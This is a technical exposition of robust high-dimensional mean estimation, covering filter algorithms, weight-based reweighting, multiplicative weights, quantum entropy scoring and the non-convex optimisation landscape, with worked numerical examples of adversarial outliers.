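A variance of at most σ² in every direction implies resilience with s of order σ√ε. The converse is false. In the sample with one point 4,000 units out, that point moves the mean by only about 0.1, so the set is resilient, but it raises the largest eigenvalue to 400. Steinhardt and colleagues prove a partial converse. If a set is (s, 1/2)-resilient, at least half of its points form a core whose variance is at most 288s² in every direction. A finer version keeps a fraction 1 − ε of the points, and for resilience of order σ√ε, the variance of this larger core is of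 order σ² log(1/ε).

Neither bound depends on the dimension, so an algorithm that looks for a large subset with small variance loses little compared with one that looks for any resilient subset. The corresponding statement for third moments is false, because the bound must then grow with a power of the dimension.

### Outliers that may stay

Data can contain outliers even when the largest eigenvalue is small. If the adversary in the running example scatters the 2,000 outliers in random directions, they barely move the average, and their covariance is close to the identity matrix. The corrupted sample then has a variance of about 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 in every direction, as a clean sample would, and an algorithm can leave all the outliers in place.

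A small eigenvalue guarantees that the average is accurate, but a large one does not show that it is inaccurate. Suppose the adversary puts 1,000 outliers at 20 units along v and the other 1,000 at 20 units in the opposite direction. The outliers' mean is then μ, so Δ is close to zero and the average hardly moves. But their variance along v is 400, which raises the sample variance in that direction to 0.95 + 0.05 × 400 ≈ 21. This is slightly more than in the harmful attack, where all the outliers were on one side. An algorithm that uses only the eigenvalue cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to reduce the variance in both.

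### From subsets to weights

Many algorithms reduce the influence of suspicious points gradually instead of deleting them. They give each point x_i a weight w_i and use the weighted mean Σ w_i x_i and the corresponding weighted covariance. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and obey a cap:

w_i ≤ 1/((1 − ε)n).

With 40,000 points and ε = 0.05, equal weights are 1/40,000 and the cap on each weight is 1/38,000. Deleting 2,000 points and weighting the rest equally puts every remaining point at the cap. Halving the weights of 4,000 points removes the same total weight, and rescaling then brings the other 36,000 points to the cap. The cap stops an algorithm from putting all the weight on a few points close together, which would give a tiny variance even if their mean were far from the true mean.

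Every capped weighting is an average of weightings that delete exactly εn points and give the rest equal weight (assuming εn is a whole number). Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, call this fact folklore. This fact extends the stability conditions from subsets to weights, because if the mean of every large subset is within δ of μ, so is any average of those means.

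The certificate carries over with slightly larger constants. The εn outliers can hold a total weight of at most ε/(1 − ε), or 5.3% for ε = 0.05. Putting this fraction in place of ε in the covariance split gives a bound of

√(ελ/(1 − 2ε))

on the shift from the weighted mean of the inliers, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. For λ = 2 the bound is 0.33 rather than 0.32. The inliers' weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are at most 1/((1 − 2ε)n), so they amount to removing up to 2ε of the clean sample. If that sample is (2ε, δ)-stable, the weighted mean of the inliers is within δ of μ.

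Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, give a bound with explicit constants that covers both parts of the error. Suppose (1 − ε)n good points have a variance of at most λ₀ in every direction. Then any capped weighting of the whole sample has a mean within

(√(2ελ₀) + √(ελ))/(1 − 2ε)

of the good points' mean. With λ₀ = 1, λ = 2 and ε = 0.05, this distance is 0.70. The good points may be any large set with a small variance, so the bound does not require anyone to know which points the adversary changed. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, point out that it also covers deletions, because a set with a bounded covariance still has one after losing a small fraction of its points.

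Oliveira and colleagues prove a version of the certificate without separating inliers from outliers. Along each direction, they clip every point's deviation from μ at a level B, which is of order σ/√ε when the sample is large. The clipped values are at most B in size, so corrupting or reweighting a fraction ε of the data changes their average by order εB, or σ√ε. With high probability, only a fraction of order ε of the points lie beyond B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the part of their deviations beyond B moves the mean by at most the square root of the product of their total weight and their contribution to the variance. This gives the same factor √(ε/(1 − ε)) as in the covariance split. The proof can treat outliers within B of μ like inliers because they shift the mean no more than inliers at the same place would.

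If the clean sample is stable, putting equal weight on (1 − ε)n surviving clean points gives a capped weighting whose covariance has a small largest eigenvalue. When σ = 1, this eigenvalue is at most 1 + δ²/ε by the second stability condition. An algorithm does not have to find this weighting, because any capped weighting whose covariance has a largest eigenvalue of the same order gives an error of order √ε, even if it leaves some outliers at full weight and removes some inliers.

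## The filter, step by step

A filter looks for a large part of the data whose covariance has a small top eigenvalue, and returns the average of that part. For data with a covariance bound σ², the steps are:

1. Discard points that are extremely far from most of the others.
2. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v.
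4. If λ is at most Cσ², where C is a fixed constant, return m and stop.
5. Otherwise, give each point x the score τ(x) = (v·(x − m))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Draw a threshold T at random between 0 and the largest score, remove every point whose score is at least T, and go back to step 2.

In pseudocode:

```
function FILTER(S, σ², C)
    S ← PRUNE(S)
    repeat
        m    ← mean of S
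        λ, v ← top eigenvalue and eigenvector of the covariance of S
        if λ ≤ C·σ² then return m
        for each x in S:  τ(x) ← (v·(x − m))²
        T ← uniform random number in [0, largest τ]
        S ← points of S with τ(x) < T
```

Steps 2 to 6 are the filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017, with C = 9. In their description, the filter multiplies the largest distance along v by a random number Z between 0 and 1 with probability density 2z, and removes the points beyond the result. Since Z² is uniform, this is the same as drawing a uniform threshold for the squared distances.

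The pruning step comes from the 2016 paper. Diakonikolas and colleagues compute all pairwise distances and drop any point that is too far from more than 2εn others. For Gaussian data, "too far" means a distance of order √(d log n). In the running example with 400 coordinates, two clean points are about √800 ≈ 28 units apart, and so are a clean point and an outlier, so pruning removes neither kind of point. The 2017 filter has no pruning step because each round already removes the farthest point along v. Pruning can still save rounds when an outlier is extremely far away. A single outlier a million units away has a score of 10¹², and a threshold drawn from the range up to that score will almost certainly remove only that outlier.

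### One round in 400 dimensions

Suppose the running example has only n = 8,000 points, with 7,600 inliers and 400 outliers 20 units out along v. The sampling error is now about 0.23, and the inliers' sample variance is between about 0.6 and 1.5, depending on the direction. A stopping threshold of 4 (C = 4 and σ = 1) leaves some room above this range.

As before, the outliers move the mean by 1 and raise the top eigenvalue to about 20, so the filter does not stop. Each outlier is 19 units from the new mean m along v, so its score is 361. The inliers' average score is about 2, of which 1 comes from their variance and 1 from the distance between their mean and m. Hardly any inlier scores above 25, so the largest score is 361 and the threshold is uniform between 0 and 361. The filter removes all 400 outliers, because their scores reach any threshold in that range. It removes an inlier with score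 τ with probability τ/361, so on average it removes 7,600 × 2/361 ≈ 42 inliers. In the next round the top eigenvalue is about 1.5 and the filter returns the mean.

The number of inliers removed varies widely around 42. In more than 95% of runs, the threshold is above 16 and the filter removes at most about ten inliers. In about one run in 90, the threshold is below 4 and the filter removes more than 1,200. At T = 4, most of the removed inliers are on the side opposite the outliers, and removing them shifts the mean of the rest by about 0.28.

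### Why the threshold is random

When the clean data are sub-Gaussian, a filter can set its threshold without randomness. The tail bound limits how many inliers can lie beyond any given distance along v. If several times that many points lie beyond some distance, most of them must be outliers, and the filter can remove them all. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a distance exists whenever the variance along v is too large, and that fewer than a third of the removed points are inliers.

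The outliers have also moved the mean, so the 2017 version adds a slack of 3√(ε(λ − 1)) to the distance. In the example the slack is 2.9. The test's bound is that fewer than 1% of the points in clean data lie beyond a distance of 4 plus this slack. Here 5% do, so the filter removes them.

A covariance bound gives no comparable test, because it allows a few inliers to be very far out or many to be at a moderate distance. Two datasets of 20,000 points, projected onto v, with σ = 1, illustrate this. In both, most points are at 0 and the rest are split evenly between the two sides of 0 where possible.

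- Dataset A has 100 inliers at distance 10 and 20 outliers at distance 100.
- Dataset B has one inlier at distance 100 and 1,000 outliers at distance 10.

The inliers' variance is about 0.5 in both cases, well within the bound. A fixed cutoff at 5 removes five times as many inliers as outliers from A. A cutoff at 50 works for A, but it removes the one distant inlier from B and none of B's outliers.

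The largest score is 10,000 in both datasets, so under the random threshold a point at distance 10, which has a score of 100, has a 1% chance of removal. On average, the first round removes one inlier and 20 outliers from A, and one inlier and ten outliers from B. In B, the first round has a 99% chance of removing only the inlier. The largest score is then about 100, and the next round removes all the outliers.

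The random threshold works because it removes each point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean, and the covariance bound limits the sum of these squared distances over the inliers, whatever their distribution.

### Why the filter removes more outliers than inliers

To prove this in general, suppose the current data have N points, a fraction ε′ of them are outliers, and the inliers' variance is at most V in every direction. The average score is the variance along v, which is λ, so the scores add up to Nλ.

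An inlier's average score is the inliers' variance along v plus the squared distance from their mean to m along v. The first part is at most V. The covariance split from the previous section bounds the second part by ε′λ/(1 − ε′). The inliers' scores therefore add up to at most

(1 − ε′)N × (V + ε′λ/(1 − ε′)) = N((1 − ε′)V + ε′λ).

This is at most half of the total Nλ whenever

λ ≥ 2(1 − ε′)V/(1 − 2ε′).

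The filter removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the largest score. If the inliers have at most half of the total score, the filter removes at most as many inliers as outliers in expectation. With V = 1.5 and ε′ = 0.05, this condition on the scores is λ ≥ 3.2, so it holds in every round that does not stop at the threshold of 4. In the attack above, the inliers have about 9.5% of the total score.

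The condition is also why the stopping threshold must be a multiple of σ² rather than σ² itself. If λ is only slightly above the inliers' variance, most of the variance along v may come from inliers, and removing points by score would then mostly remove clean data.

*A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) still uses this kind of argument. It proves that each round of its algorithm either ends with an accurate covariance estimate or removes, on average, more contaminated points than clean ones.

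### From one round to the whole run

A favourable average in each round does not rule out a run of bad luck. To bound the total loss, let Φ be the number of outliers still in the data plus the number of inliers removed so far. It starts at εn, or 400 in the example. Removing an outlier lowers it by 1 and removing an inlier raises it by 1, so on average it does not increase in any round. Probabilists call such a sequence a supermartingale. (The 2017 paper and the survey by Diakonikolas and Kane both write "sub-martingale", which usually means the opposite.)

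Suppose we stop the process if Φ ever reaches 1,200. The expected value of Φ when the process ends is still at most 400, and Φ cannot be negative, so it reaches 1,200 with probability at most 1/3. Therefore, with probability at least 2/3, the filter removes fewer than 1,200 of the 7,600 inliers over the whole run.

Removing inliers can raise the variance of those that remain. But if Φ stays below 1,200, the required value of λ rises from 3.2 to at most 3.6, which is still below the stopping threshold. The filter must eventually stop because every round removes at least one point.

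When it does, at least 6,400 inliers remain and the top eigenvalue is at most 4, so the certificate bounds the error by about 1.1. This is slightly more than the shift of 1 that the attack causes in the plain average, although a typical run of the filter has an error of only about 0.23. Unlike that shift, the bound does not depend on the dimension. With 40,000 coordinates and 800,000 points, the same attack would move the plain average by 10, while the bound for the filter would still be about 1.1.

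Published constants are no better. In the 2017 proof, the inliers have at most about a quarter of the total score, so on average the filter removes at least two outliers for every inlier. The proof then allows the filter to remove up to a fraction 9ε of the inliers, and one step of the proof requires 6√ε to be at most 1/2, which limits ε to about 0.7%. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) gives an explicit error bound for the same filter. If the filter removes nothing, the mean is within 3√48 · √((M + V)ε) of the inliers' mean, where M is the variance bound that the user supplies and 3√48 is about 21.

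### Outliers in two directions

Some outliers can have ordinary scores until the filter has removed other outliers. Suppose the adversary puts 200 outliers 20 units out along v₁ and the other 200 outliers 15 units out along a perpendicular direction v₂. The variance is about 10.7 along v₁ and 6.4 along v₂, so the top eigenvector is close to v₁. The first group's scores along this eigenvector are about 380. The second group's are about 1.3, almost the same as the inliers' average of 1.2.

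The first round removes the first group and, on average, one outlier from the second group and about 25 inliers. The direction of largest variance is then v₂, and the second group's scores rise to about 214. The second round removes the rest of the second group and about 41 inliers. The filter removes more inliers in total than in the one-direction attack, but it still finds all the outliers.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) saw the same effect in *Sever* when they applied a filter to the gradients of a spam classifier. Some outliers scored zero at first because the classifier labelled them correctly. They became detectable only after the filter removed other outliers and the classifier was refitted.

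### Outliers at a moderate distance

If all 400 outliers are only 6 units out along v, they shift the mean by 0.3 and raise the variance to about 2.7. That variance is below the threshold of 4, so the filter stops at once and leaves every outlier in the data. An adversary can shift the mean by at most about 0.4 this way, by placing the outliers just under 8 units away.

Splitting the outliers between directions does not help the adversary. With 100 outliers 15 units out in each of four perpendicular directions, the top eigenvalue is about 3.8 and the total shift in the mean is 0.375. Splitting lowers the variance in each direction, so the adversary can place the outliers farther out, but shifts in perpendicular directions combine only as the square root of the sum of their squares.

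When the outliers are 9 units away, the variance is 4.8 and the filter acts. The outliers' scores are about 73, so removing all 400 also removes about 125 inliers on average, compared with 42 when the outliers were 20 units away.

If the analyst knows that the data are Gaussian with covariance I, a tail-bound filter can detect all of these outliers, because almost no clean point is 6 or more units from the mean in a given direction. Under a covariance bound alone, the same points could be clean, since up to 1/36 of the clean data (2.8%) may lie that far out.

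### Lowering weights instead of removing points

The soft version of the filter uses the weighted mean and covariance, with all weights initially 1/n. Instead of removing a point with probability τ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest score, it multiplies the point's weight by

1 − τ/τ_max.

In the attack with 400 outliers at 20 units, every outlier's weight falls to zero in one step. An inlier with a score of 2 loses 2/361 of its weight, and the inliers together lose the weight of about 42 points. This equals the expected loss in the random version, but here it is the same in every run.

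The same proof works with weights in place of counts. Since outliers lose at least as much weight as inliers in every step, Φ never increases, and no probability argument is necessary. In the example, the inliers can lose at most the weight of 400 points, and the bound on the error falls from 1.1 to about 0.8.

A third option is to remove each point independently with probability τ/τ_max. In the example, this usually removes 42 inliers, give or take about 13. Diakonikolas and Kane state that the probability of failure is exponentially small in εn when points are removed independently.

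Their survey nevertheless favours a single random threshold in practice. The soft version guarantees only that one weight reaches zero per step, so it may need as many as εn steps, while the random versions usually remove several points at once. They also argue that the larger variation of a single threshold can be an advantage, because Φ does not increase on average and so a chance of an unusually bad result must come with a chance of an unusually good one.

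Both the soft and the random versions can reach the smaller errors possible when the covariance is known, if the scores are changed. Suppose ε is 0.05, the inliers' variance is 1 and λ is 1.5. The inliers contribute 0.95 of the 1.5, so scoring every point would remove mostly inliers. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore keep only the largest εn scores and set the rest to zero. If the inliers are Gaussian, the most extreme 5% of them contribute only about 0.28 to the variance, while the outliers contribute about 0.55, so the outliers again have the larger share of the remaining scores. This "universal" filter needs only stability, not a tail bound.

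### The convex-programming method

The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues also has a second algorithm, which searches for good weights by convex optimisation. For Gaussian data with covariance I, it looks for capped weights such that the matrix

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

is close to I. The set of such weights is convex, so an average of two solutions is also a solution, and standard methods could find one if μ were known. But μ is the quantity to estimate. Replacing it with the weighted mean makes the problem non-convex, because the weighted mean changes with the weights.

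The algorithm gets around this by testing one candidate w at a time. It computes the weighted mean and covariance for w, and accepts w if the covariance's top eigenvalue is small. Otherwise it fixes the mean and the top eigenvector, and scores the points as the filter does. With these fixed, the average score is a linear function of the weights. It is large at w but much smaller at the ideal weights, which are uniform on the surviving clean points. A hyperplane therefore separates w from the ideal weights, and the algorithm can discard every candidate on w's side.

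The ellipsoid method repeats this test. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the ideal weights, tests its centre, cuts off the half that the test rules out, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of steps is polynomial, but each takes a lot of computation. With 8,000 points, the ellipsoid has 8,000 dimensions and its matrix has 64 million entries, whereas a filter needs only one eigenvector per round.

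At first, the convex method was proven to work with fewer samples than the filter. The 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that the filter also needs close to the minimum number of samples, and filters have since been the usual choice in practice. Both methods use the same scores, but the convex method uses them to rule out weightings, while the filter uses them to rule out points.

### What the analyst must know

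The filter in the pseudocode uses σ, but it uses ε only in the pruning step. If σ is set too high, the filter stops too early. In the example, setting σ = 3 instead of 1 raises the stopping threshold from 4 to 36. The attack's eigenvalue of 20 is then below the threshold, so the filter returns the plain average, which has an error of 1. The guarantee still holds, but its error bound is three times as large.

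Setting σ too low can be worse, because the filter then removes clean data. Suppose 8,000 clean Gaussian points have a variance of 4 in every direction and the analyst sets σ = 1. The sample covariance has a top eigenvalue of about 6, so the filter removes more than 500 points, about one in 15, in the first round and then continues in other directions. With symmetric data this mostly wastes samples, but with skewed data it also biases the estimate. If 99% of a clean dataset is at 0 and 1% is at 10, a filter with σ² set to 0.1 removes every point at 10 and returns 0 instead of the mean, 0.1.

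If ε is known but σ is not, the soft filter can use a different stopping rule. In a 2020 paper on stability by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the filter keeps lowering weights until the total has fallen from 1 to 1 − 2ε, whatever the eigenvalue. While the eigenvalue is too large, at least half of the weight removed comes from outliers, whose total weight is at most ε. The eigenvalue must therefore reach an acceptable level before the filter has removed 2ε. Later steps remove too little weight to do much harm, and the error is of the same order as with a known σ. However, the filter removes 2ε of the weight even from clean data. In the example, it removes weight equal to that of 800 points, although the data contain only 400 outliers.

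Filters with a tail bound also use ε. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method for converting an estimator that needs a tight upper bound on ε into one that needs none, with almost the same accuracy. One simple way is to run the estimator for several guesses of ε. Each guess gives an estimate and an error bound, which together define a ball. The ball for any guess above the true ε contains μ, so all of these balls overlap. The analyst takes the smallest guess whose ball overlaps those of all larger guesses. If the true ε is among the guesses, the error is at most three times the error bound for the true ε.

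Even with the right parameters, thresholds from the theory can be too cautious. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of their earlier filter removed no outliers at all in many realistic cases. They made two changes:

- They measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean. In the example this reduces the error in the centre from 1 to 0.066 and the expected loss of inliers from 42 to about 19.
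- They adjusted a constant in the tail bound by binary search until the filter removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points.

In the *Sever* experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random threshold with a fixed rule that runs for a set number of rounds and removes a set fraction of the points, those with the highest scores, in each round. For regression, they removed a fraction ε/2 in each of four rounds. In the example, this rule would remove all 400 outliers in the first two rounds and about 400 inliers in the last two. The rule doesn't require a value for σ, but the proof for the random threshold does not cover it.

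### When coordinates arrive one at a time

The filter needs all the coordinates at once. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where they arrive over time. In each of T rounds, n sensors report new coordinates, and an adversary controls a fraction ε of the sensors. After each round, the algorithm must estimate the mean of the new coordinates, and it cannot revise the estimate later. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all rounds.

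Filtering each round separately fails. Suppose the 400 coordinates of the running example arrive one per round and the adversary's direction v is the diagonal. No single coordinate then has an unusual variance, so the filter never removes anything. Each estimate is off by 0.05, and the total error after 400 rounds is 0.05 × √400 = 1. In general the error grows as √T. Carrying the weights over between rounds makes no difference here, because no round triggers a change in them.

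Kane and colleagues instead run the soft filter in each round on all the coordinates received so far. After t rounds of the example, the outliers are √t units out along the diagonal, and the variance in that direction is about 0.95 + 0.0475t. The variance reaches the threshold of 4 after about 64 rounds, and the filter then removes the outliers. The estimates up to that point have a combined error of about 0.05 × √64 = 0.4, and the attack does not affect later ones.

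For any clean sample that is (ε, δ)-stable, the total error is provably of order δ log T, compared with δ for an algorithm that sees all the data first. Under a covariance bound of 1, the error bound becomes order √ε log T. The proof relies on the filter removing a total weight of only order ε over all rounds, which limits how inconsistent its later weights can be with its earlier estimates.

They also show that the usual properties of a filter are not enough to remove the logarithm. If we know only that the filter removes more corrupted points than clean ones and that the remaining data have bounded covariance on the coordinates seen so far, the error can still be of order ε log T. In their construction, the outliers form T small groups. Each group's values increase up to a different round and are zero afterwards. The filter removes each group only after its peak, so in most rounds many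 groups remain and bias the estimate in the same direction.

This lower bound applies to any proof that uses only those two properties, not to every online algorithm. Kane and colleagues give an algorithm whose error does not depend on T when the coordinates are independent and satisfy suitable moment or tail bounds, but the number of samples it needs is exponential in the total number of coordinates. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve an error independent of T, even for Gaussian data with covariance I.

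## Filtering as optimisation over weights

The filter, its soft version and the convex-programming method all look for capped weights whose weighted covariance has a small top eigenvalue. Stated directly, the problem is to

minimise ‖Σ_w‖ over all capped weights w,

where Σ_w is the weighted covariance matrix, taken around the weighted mean μ_w. Because of the certificate, weights that come within a constant factor of the minimum are good enough.

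### Why the problem is not convex

The top eigenvalue of Σ_w is not convex in w, so convexity can't be used to show that every local minimum is global. A convex function's value at the average of two points is never above the larger of its values at those points. Suppose 80% of a one-dimensional dataset is at 0, 10% is at −10 and 10% is at 10, with ε = 0.1. Discarding either the points at −10 or those at 10 leaves a variance of 9.9. The average of these two weightings puts equal weight on −10 and 10, and its variance is 11.1.

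The moving centre causes this. Around the fixed centre 0, the average squared distance is 11.1 for all three weightings. Each one-sided weighting has a lower variance only because its mean has moved 1.1 units towards the distant points that remain. In general, the weighted variance along a direction v is

Σ wᵢ(v·xᵢ)² − (v·μ_w)².

The first term is linear in the weights, but subtracting the square of another linear term destroys convexity.

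### Multiplicative weights

Hopkins and colleagues solve the problem with a standard method from online learning. It starts with equal weights. In each round it scores the points along the top eigenvector v, as the soft filter does, and then updates every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ(1 − ητᵢ/ρ).

Here η is a step size, set to 1/2, and ρ is a fixed upper bound on the scores, such as the squared diameter of the data. The new weights no longer sum to 1, so the algorithm replaces them with the closest capped weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To do this, it scales all the weights up by a common factor and lowers any that exceed the cap to the cap. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the weighted mean from the round with the smallest top eigenvalue.

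This algorithm is close to the soft filter, but its proof is different. The proof treats the algorithm as a player in a repeated game, rather than counting how much weight inliers and outliers lose. In each round, the player divides its weight among the n points and loses the weighted average of their scores. A regret bound compares the player's total loss with that of a player who keeps the same weights throughout. For multiplicative weights, the player's average loss over T rounds is at most (1 + η) times the average loss of any fixed capped weighting, plus a term proportional to 1/T.

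The player's loss in a round is the variance along v, which is the top eigenvalue λ. For the comparison, take equal weights on (1 − ε)n good points whose variance is at most λ₀ in every direction. Their loss is their variance along v plus the squared distance, along v, from their mean to the current weighted mean. The certificate limits that distance. For ε = 0.05, the bound with explicit constants from the earlier section makes its square at most 0.25λ₀ + 0.12λ. If λ̄ is the average of the top eigenvalues over all rounds and R is the shrinking term, the regret bound becomes

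λ̄ ≤ 1.5 × (1.25λ₀ + 0.12λ̄) + R.

Only a small multiple of λ̄ appears on the right, so λ̄ is at most about 2.3λ₀ + 1.2R. Once there have been enough rounds to bring R down to λ₀, λ̄ is at most 3.5λ₀, and the best round is at least as good as the average. The certificate then puts the weighted mean within 0.82√λ₀ of the good points' mean. Since λ₀ is of order σ² under a covariance bound, the same steps give an error of order σ√ε for any small ε. (The published proof has a constant of 60 instead of 3.5, because it covers ε up to 0.1 and allows approximate eigenvectors.)

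In the running example with 40,000 points, the squared diameter is about 1,200 and R falls to λ₀ after about 100 rounds. The basic filter handles the attack in this example in one round, but the regret bound holds for every attack. After pruning, the squared diameter is at most of order dλ₀/ε, so the number of rounds is at most of order d. Each round takes time of order nd up to logarithmic factors, so the total time is about nd².

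For sub-Gaussian data with covariance I, Hopkins and colleagues lower the step size η from 1/2 to ε. The factor 1 + η multiplies the good points' variance of 1, so a step size of 1/2 could leave an excess variance of 0.5, which is far too large to achieve an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)). The smaller steps raise the running time to about nd²/ε³.

### Scoring many directions at once

A filter that tests one direction per round can need order d rounds in d dimensions. For example, an adversary can divide 2,000 outliers among 50 perpendicular directions, 40 in each, with the groups at different distances from the mean, between 60 and 89 units. Pruning cannot remove them under a covariance bound alone, since 5% of clean points in 400 dimensions may lie √(400/0.05) ≈ 89 units from the mean. Each group raises the variance in its direction above the stopping threshold of 4. But the top eigenvector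 points almost entirely towards the farthest remaining group, so the filter removes roughly one group per round and needs about 50 rounds.

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, replace the single direction with a weighted mixture of all the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ gets a weight proportional to exp(αλⱼ), and the weights sum to 1. A point's score is the weighted average of its squared distances from the mean along these directions. In matrix form, with m the mean and Σ the covariance of the current data,

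τᵢ = (xᵢ − m)ᵀU(xᵢ − m), where U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ).

This U maximises α·tr(UΣ) plus the quantum entropy −tr(U log U), which increases as U spreads its weight more evenly over directions. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary filter's. The table compares the outliers' scores in two attacks. The inliers are Gaussian, and their average score is between 1 and 2 in every case.

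| Setting | 2,000 outliers at one spot, 20 units out | 50 groups of 40 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (distance only) | 0.9 | 9 to 20 |
| α = 0.5 | 350 | 16 to 300 |
| Very large α (top eigenvector only) | 361 | 7,900 for one group, far lower for the rest |

Only α = 0.5 gives high scores to all the outliers in both attacks.

The full algorithm works in stages, each of which lowers the top eigenvalue by at least a quarter. Let Λ be the top eigenvalue at the start of a stage. In each round, the algorithm sums the covariance matrices from the stage so far, divides by Λ, and computes U from the result. If the average score under U is above Λ/3, it lowers the weights of high-scoring points until the average is below that level. Lowering weights can only reduce the variance in each direction, so a direction with large variance at the end of the stage had large variance in every round. Its summed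 variance would keep growing, and U would put more and more weight on that direction until the algorithm lowered the weights of high-scoring points.

A regret bound for matrices makes this precise. After T rounds, the top eigenvalue is at most (2/3 + log d/T)Λ, which is below 3Λ/4 for T = 20 log d. About log d stages are enough, so the total number of rounds is of order (log d)². With 400 dimensions, each stage takes 120 rounds, so the guarantee is no better than the simple filter's. With a million dimensions, each stage takes 276 rounds, while a filter that tests one direction at a time can take up to a million rounds in total.

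Computing U would be slow because it has d² entries. Dong and colleagues instead apply a truncated series for the matrix exponential to a few random vectors, which gives every score to within about 1%. Their algorithm runs in time nd up to logarithmic factors, close to the time needed to read the data. The best earlier guarantees were nd² and nd/ε⁶, where the factor 1/ε⁶ is 64 million at ε = 0.05. Oliveira and colleagues' 2026 comparison of reweighting methods still lists this algorithm as the fastest.

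### Gradient descent and the limit at one third

One could also ignore the lack of convexity and run gradient descent. The derivative of the variance along v with respect to wᵢ is

(v·xᵢ)² − 2(v·μ_w)(v·xᵢ) = τᵢ − (v·μ_w)².

The gradient with respect to a point's weight is the point's filter score minus a constant that is the same for every point. The constant has no effect because the weights must sum to 1. Gradient descent therefore subtracts a multiple of each point's score from its weight, whereas the soft filter multiplies the weight by a factor that depends on the score.

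In a non-convex problem, gradient descent may stop at a stationary point, where no small permitted change to the weights lowers the objective to first order, even though much better weights exist. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, proved that in this problem even an approximate stationary point gives an accurate mean. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization* (2021) shortens the proof and extends it to data with a covariance bound. It shows that moving the current weights w slightly towards the ideal weights w*, which are equal on the good points, lowers the objective unless w is already good enough.

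Let λ be the top eigenvalue at w, λ₀ the top eigenvalue at w*, and D the distance between the two weighted means. Moving a small fraction h of the way from w to w* changes the top eigenvalue by at most h(λ₀ + D² − λ), to first order. The D² term appears because mixing two groups with different means adds variance. At a stationary point this change cannot be negative, so λ ≤ λ₀ + D².

The cap ensures that w and w* differ in at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of their weight. The earlier argument about deleting part of a distribution then gives

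D ≤ √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) · (√λ + √λ₀).

Substituting this into the previous inequality and solving for λ gives, for ε below 1/3,

λ ≤ λ₀ · ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))².

At ε = 0.05, every stationary point has a top eigenvalue of at most 1.25λ₀. The bound rises to 49λ₀ at ε = 0.3 and becomes infinite at ε = 1/3.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, under a covariance bound, all stationary points are approximate global minima if and only if ε is below 1/3. A one-dimensional example shows how this can fail for larger ε. Suppose 60% of the data are inliers at 0, 40% are outliers at 10, and ε = 0.4. An algorithm that has discarded two thirds of the inliers has a third of its weight at 0 and two thirds at 10. The weighted mean is 6.7, so the inliers' scores are 44 and the outliers' only 11. Gradient descent would move more weight to the outliers, but they are already at the cap, so the algorithm stays at this point.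 The variance there is 22, whereas putting all the weight on the inliers would give a variance of 0. For ε below 1/3, the outliers can never hold half the weight, so the weighted mean in such an example always stays closer to the inliers.

For other problems, including linear regression, Zhu and colleagues found stationary points arbitrarily far from the global minimum. They replace the gradient with a "generalised quasi-gradient", a direction that need not be the objective's gradient but still leads to an approximate minimum. Filters follow such directions, so they can succeed where plain gradient descent has no guarantee.

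The proven bounds on the number of gradient descent steps are much less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues proved a bound of about n²d⁴, which they call fairly loose. Hopkins and colleagues lowered it to about nd²/ε² by applying a regret bound. Their bound is still pessimistic because the proof allows the starting weights to be √2 away from the ideal ones, as they could be if the weights were not capped. With 40,000 points and ε = 0.05, two capped weightings are at most 0.0017 apart. The bound on the number of steps is proportional to the square of this distance, so replacing √2 with 0.0017 reduces it by a factor of about 700,000.

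### A hidden convex problem

In November 2026, Oliveira and colleagues gave a different explanation for why these methods work. If the true mean μ and covariance Σ were known, one could minimise

F(w) = the largest eigenvalue of Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ − Σ,

where the first Σ is a sum over the points and the last is the covariance matrix. With μ fixed, the matrix is linear in the weights, so F is convex. Nobody can compute F from the data, but the filter's scores serve as approximate gradients of it.

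Whether this works depends on two quantities. Let D again be the distance between the current weighted mean and that of the best weights, and suppose it is large compared with the unavoidable statistical error. By the certificate, F must then exceed its minimum by about D²(1 − ε)/ε. On the other side, the scores use the wrong centre, and this costs about 2D². One D² comes from measuring the current variance around μ_w instead of μ, and another from measuring the ideal weights' variance around μ_w. A step in the direction of the scores is certain to make progress if

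(1 − ε)/ε > 2,

which is the same as ε < 1/3. The ratio is 19 at ε = 0.05, 2.3 at ε = 0.3 and 1.5 at ε = 0.4. Strictly, ε here is the fraction of weight that the algorithm may discard, which must be slightly larger than the fraction of outliers. Approximate eigenvectors lower the limit a little. If the variance along the computed direction is only guaranteed to be 7/8 of the maximum, the proof requires ε below 0.318.

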